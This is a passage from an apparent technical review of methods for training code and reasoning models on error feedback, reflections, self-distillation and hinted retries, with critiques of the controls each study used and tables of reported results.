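The control should therefore be a copy of the model trained on correct answers that the model sampled without feedback. Both copies should train on equal numbers of answers to the same tasks. Otherwise the answers from retries will tend to come from harder tasks, since the model retries only tasks it failed. The training examples should contain the task and the correct answer but not the error message, because neither copy will have one at test time.

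Even with these controls, training on saved corrections can fail for reasons unrelated to the feedback. Kumar and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own corrections wasn't enough because the mistakes in the training data didn't match those the model later made. They developed SCoRe partly for this reason.

### Training on error content

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether a small code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, could benefit from errors collected on earlier tasks, either through its prompt or its weights. Both experiments used the same 40 Python tasks, chosen because small models had repeatedly failed them, and each arm had four attempts per task.

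In the prompt experiment, a separate program called a controller had learned from past results which errors mattered most. It chose among six ways of asking for a repair and kept updating its choices during the run. The controls were the same controller without updates, a placebo with the same layout but no error content, and errors from a different task.

In the weight experiment, İşcan trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The training set had 1,964 examples, each containing a task, a failed program and a description of its error. İşcan trained a second adapter on the same material, but with the error descriptions assigned to the wrong tasks.

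| Experiment | Arm | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Error content, with updates | 10 |
| Prompt | Error content, no updates | 7 |
| Prompt | Placebo | 12 |
| Prompt | Errors from another task | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on real errors | 8 |
| Weights | No training | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on mismatched errors | 10 |

Without the placebo, the rise from 7 to 10 might have looked like a benefit of learning from errors. An early version of the placebo garbled the task, which would have made error content look more helpful than it was. İşcan found and corrected the flaw before the main run.

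The samples are too small to rule out useful effects. Error content and the placebo gave different results on only six tasks, with error content doing better on two and the placebo on four. The adapter trained on real errors and the untrained model each solved four tasks that the other missed. A rough 95% interval for the difference between their solve rates runs from −14 to +14 percentage points, which is wide given that the untrained model solved only 20% of the tasks. İşcan therefore describes the results as failing to confirm a benefit, not as evidence that the arms are equivalent.

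"Solved" here means that at least one program passed the public tests. İşcan planned to use the hidden tests only if the public results were positive, so these scores don't include them. The hidden tests could have changed the ranking, since only 35 of 48 cases that passed the public tests in an earlier stage of the same research programme also passed the hidden ones.

Switching the adapter off restored the original model's output exactly, so the adapter did affect the answers and a loading fault doesn't explain the result. We also found no clear sign that training had damaged existing skills. On 12 control cases without feedback, the model solved four with the adapter and three before training.

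Both adapters probably memorised much of their training data. Their training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training examples, fell below 0.002. The mismatched adapter reached that level even though its error descriptions were unrelated to the programs they were paired with, so a low loss doesn't show that the other adapter had learned how errors relate to code.

The weight experiment provides little evidence about successful retries, because neither adapter was trained on any. The training target was the error description, so the model practised describing failures rather than writing correct programs. At test time, the model still saw its previous failure and the real errors in the last two attempts at each task. In the first two attempts, which had no feedback, the three arms solved 6, 6 and 8 tasks, but İşcan doesn't say which count belongs to which arm.

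### Training on reflections

A method that rewards useful reflections produces bigger gains. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models write a short reflection after each failure and then try again. The feedback was only a notice of failure and a request to reflect. If the retry succeeded, reinforcement learning rewarded the reflection tokens but not the answer tokens.

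Afterwards, they tested the models on 12,000 function-calling problems and 15,000 problems in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows six of the ten combinations of model and task. The recovery rates are calculated from the published first- and second-attempt scores.

| Task and model | First attempt, before training | First attempt, after training | Recovery rate, before | Recovery rate, after |
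|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6% | 48.6% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| Function calls, Qwen2 7B | 66.4% | 72.2% | 8.9% | 18.3% |
| Function calls, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 68.7% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Equations, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0% | 34.9% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Equations, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 41.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Equations, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 9.9% |

First-attempt accuracy rose in all ten combinations, by 3.8 to 28.9 points. The models made these attempts before any feedback or reflection, so the improvement is in the weights. It also isn't noise, since the test sets are large.

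Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improves reasoning in general. The models may instead have learned the tasks' requirements, such as using every number exactly once. A reflection can also contain most of a solution, so rewarding it can be close to rewarding a correct answer. The main results compare the trained models with untrained ones, some about ten times larger. Without a comparison to models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, we can't tell from these results how much the reflections contributed.

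The higher recovery rates aren't clear evidence of better reflection either. Training made the models more likely to solve a problem on any attempt, so blind retries would probably have recovered more failures too.

*R³L* (2026) also trains models with reflections and retries, and reports how often a retry earned a higher reward than the original attempt. With Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 73.9% of cases on household tasks and 36.5% on a simulated shopping site. These retries took place during training with guidance available, so the figures don't measure how much improvement remains without it. Interpreting them also requires a comparison with retries made without guidance, because an independent second attempt will beat the first about half the time if rewards are graded and ties are rare.

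### Training the model to answer as if it had seen the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use error messages without asking for a new attempt. Their method, SDPO, has the model answer a question and then recalculates the probability of each token with the feedback in context. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards the recalculated ones. For a possible next token $\hat y$ at position $t$, the strength of the push is

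$$A_t(\hat y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far.

Suppose a model writing `second_largest` has reached `sorted(`. Without feedback, it gives `xs` a probability of 0.9 and `set` 0.1. With the report about `[5, 5, 3]` in context, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. $A$ is then −0.81 for `xs` and +1.79 for `set`, so training makes the model more likely to remove duplicates even when it hasn't seen the report.

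On competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO is close to a control trained on ordinary successes, since it uses only scores. But SDPO also gives a separate signal for every token instead of one for the whole answer, so the feedback's content alone doesn't explain the gap.

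SDPO also learns from ordinary successes. If any sampled answer to a question is correct, the context for the failed ones contains that answer. The error message appears only when every sampled answer failed.

On science questions and tool use, where there were no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% on separate test questions and GRPO averaged 66.6%. SDPO can therefore improve on GRPO without diagnostic feedback, though not consistently. In the detailed results, one of the ten combinations of model and subject, Olmo3-7B on chemistry, accounts for about 70% of the average advantage. Across the other nine, the advantage averages about one point.

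*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tests the feedback more directly by running SDPO with and without it. A model with 120 billion parameters had to write fast code for graphics processors. The average score was 26.3% with compiler results and error traces in the context, and 30.4% without them. Scores were lower with feedback in all three runs, by 3.2 to 5.0 points. The paper suggests that a model of this size already has the information the error traces would provide. That is plausible, but three runs on one benchmark don't show that error messages are generally useless for training.

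Other studies change what the context contains:

- **An irrelevant solution.** *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) used either the correct final answer or a full solution to an unrelated problem. Averaged over five model settings, the unrelated solution worked better. Relevant information therefore isn't always what makes this kind of training work, and experiments with feedback need a placebo here too.
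- **The model's own success.** *H²SD* (2026) compared error feedback with a correct answer sampled by the same model and with a stronger model's worked solution. Error feedback brought modest gains on two kinds of number puzzle and lowered accuracy on mazes. The stronger model's solutions worked best on all three, but they included the final answer.
- **A bare verdict.** SD-Zero, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes it, trains a model to revise its answer given only a pass-or-fail score. Comparing this with training on full error messages would show what the diagnostic content adds.

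The source of the feedback also matters. *MulFeRL* (2026) tests SDPO correctly, with a single attempt and no outside feedback. But GPT-4o wrote the feedback used in training, so an improvement could partly reflect GPT-4o's knowledge.

### Training on successful retries

*Search-RSI* (2026) comes closest to comparing successful retries with ordinary successes. It trains search agents on questions that require several linked facts. When an agent fails every initial attempt at a question, it retries with a hint about the path to the answer. The hint never contains the answer, and the method removes the hint before training on the successful retries.

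Without a hint, retries rarely succeeded, and training on the few successes added little. Training with hints helped even after the hint was removed, and how much it helped depended on what the hint contained. The full path helped most. A hint giving only the types of link between facts produced about half that gain, and one naming the intermediate people, places or things produced more. Telling the agent only how many steps it needed was no better than a plain retry, and shuffling the order of a correct path removed most of the benefit.

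The hint came from the question's known solution path, so it gave guidance that an ordinary error message wouldn't contain. It also led to many more successful retries to train on. The agent may have learned more from each success, or it may just have had more examples. Training on equal numbers of successes with and without hints, on the same questions, would distinguish between these explanations.
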